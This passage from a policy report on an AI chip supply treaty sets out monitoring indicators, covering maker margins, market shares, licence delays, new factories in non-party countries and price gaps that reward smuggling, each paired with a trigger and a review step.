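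The regulator should compare licence applications for similar machines going to similar customers. American companies might wait longer on average only because they were applying to supply riskier factories. Early warning matters most for new factories in countries outside the treaty, because the treaty has few peaceful ways to stop a plant once it has its machines. Orders for machines and job advertisements for engineers may reveal a project years before it makes a chip.

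Price gaps matter partly because they reward smuggling. If a chip costs $32,000 in a member country and $45,000 in a non-party, a courier who smuggles ten can make $130,000. A gap between members may mean that some of them can't get the chips the treaty entitles them to buy.

The trigger levels in the table are only starting points for negotiation, since no chip treaty has yet produced figures to test them against.

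| Measure and trigger | What a bad reading would suggest | What else could cause it | Review to trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers' margins: profit per chip up by a quarter in a year | The cap is giving makers scarcity profit | An AI boom, cheaper production or a better product | Early review of the cap, the permits and any levy |
| Market shares: one firm gains 10 percentage points in a year | Permits or technical standards favour that firm | A better product, or a rival's production problems | Competition review of permits, unused quota and compliance costs |
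| Licence delays by nationality: one country's firms wait twice as long for similar sales | Officials are favouring other countries' firms | Riskier customers, incomplete applications or too few staff | Independent audit of matching applications, then the treaty's dispute procedure |
| New factories in non-parties: a large order for advanced machines, or the start of building work | Outside suppliers are preparing to replace members' sales | Plans older than the treaty, or demand for car and phone chips | Emergency review of sales of machines, memory and servicing, and of the terms offered for joining |
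| Price gaps between countries: more than 15% for the same chip, after tax and shipping | Unequal access between members, or a growing reward for smuggling to non-parties | Bulk discounts, exchange rates or different warranties | Review of national allowances and domestic priority, with customs checks on missing chips |
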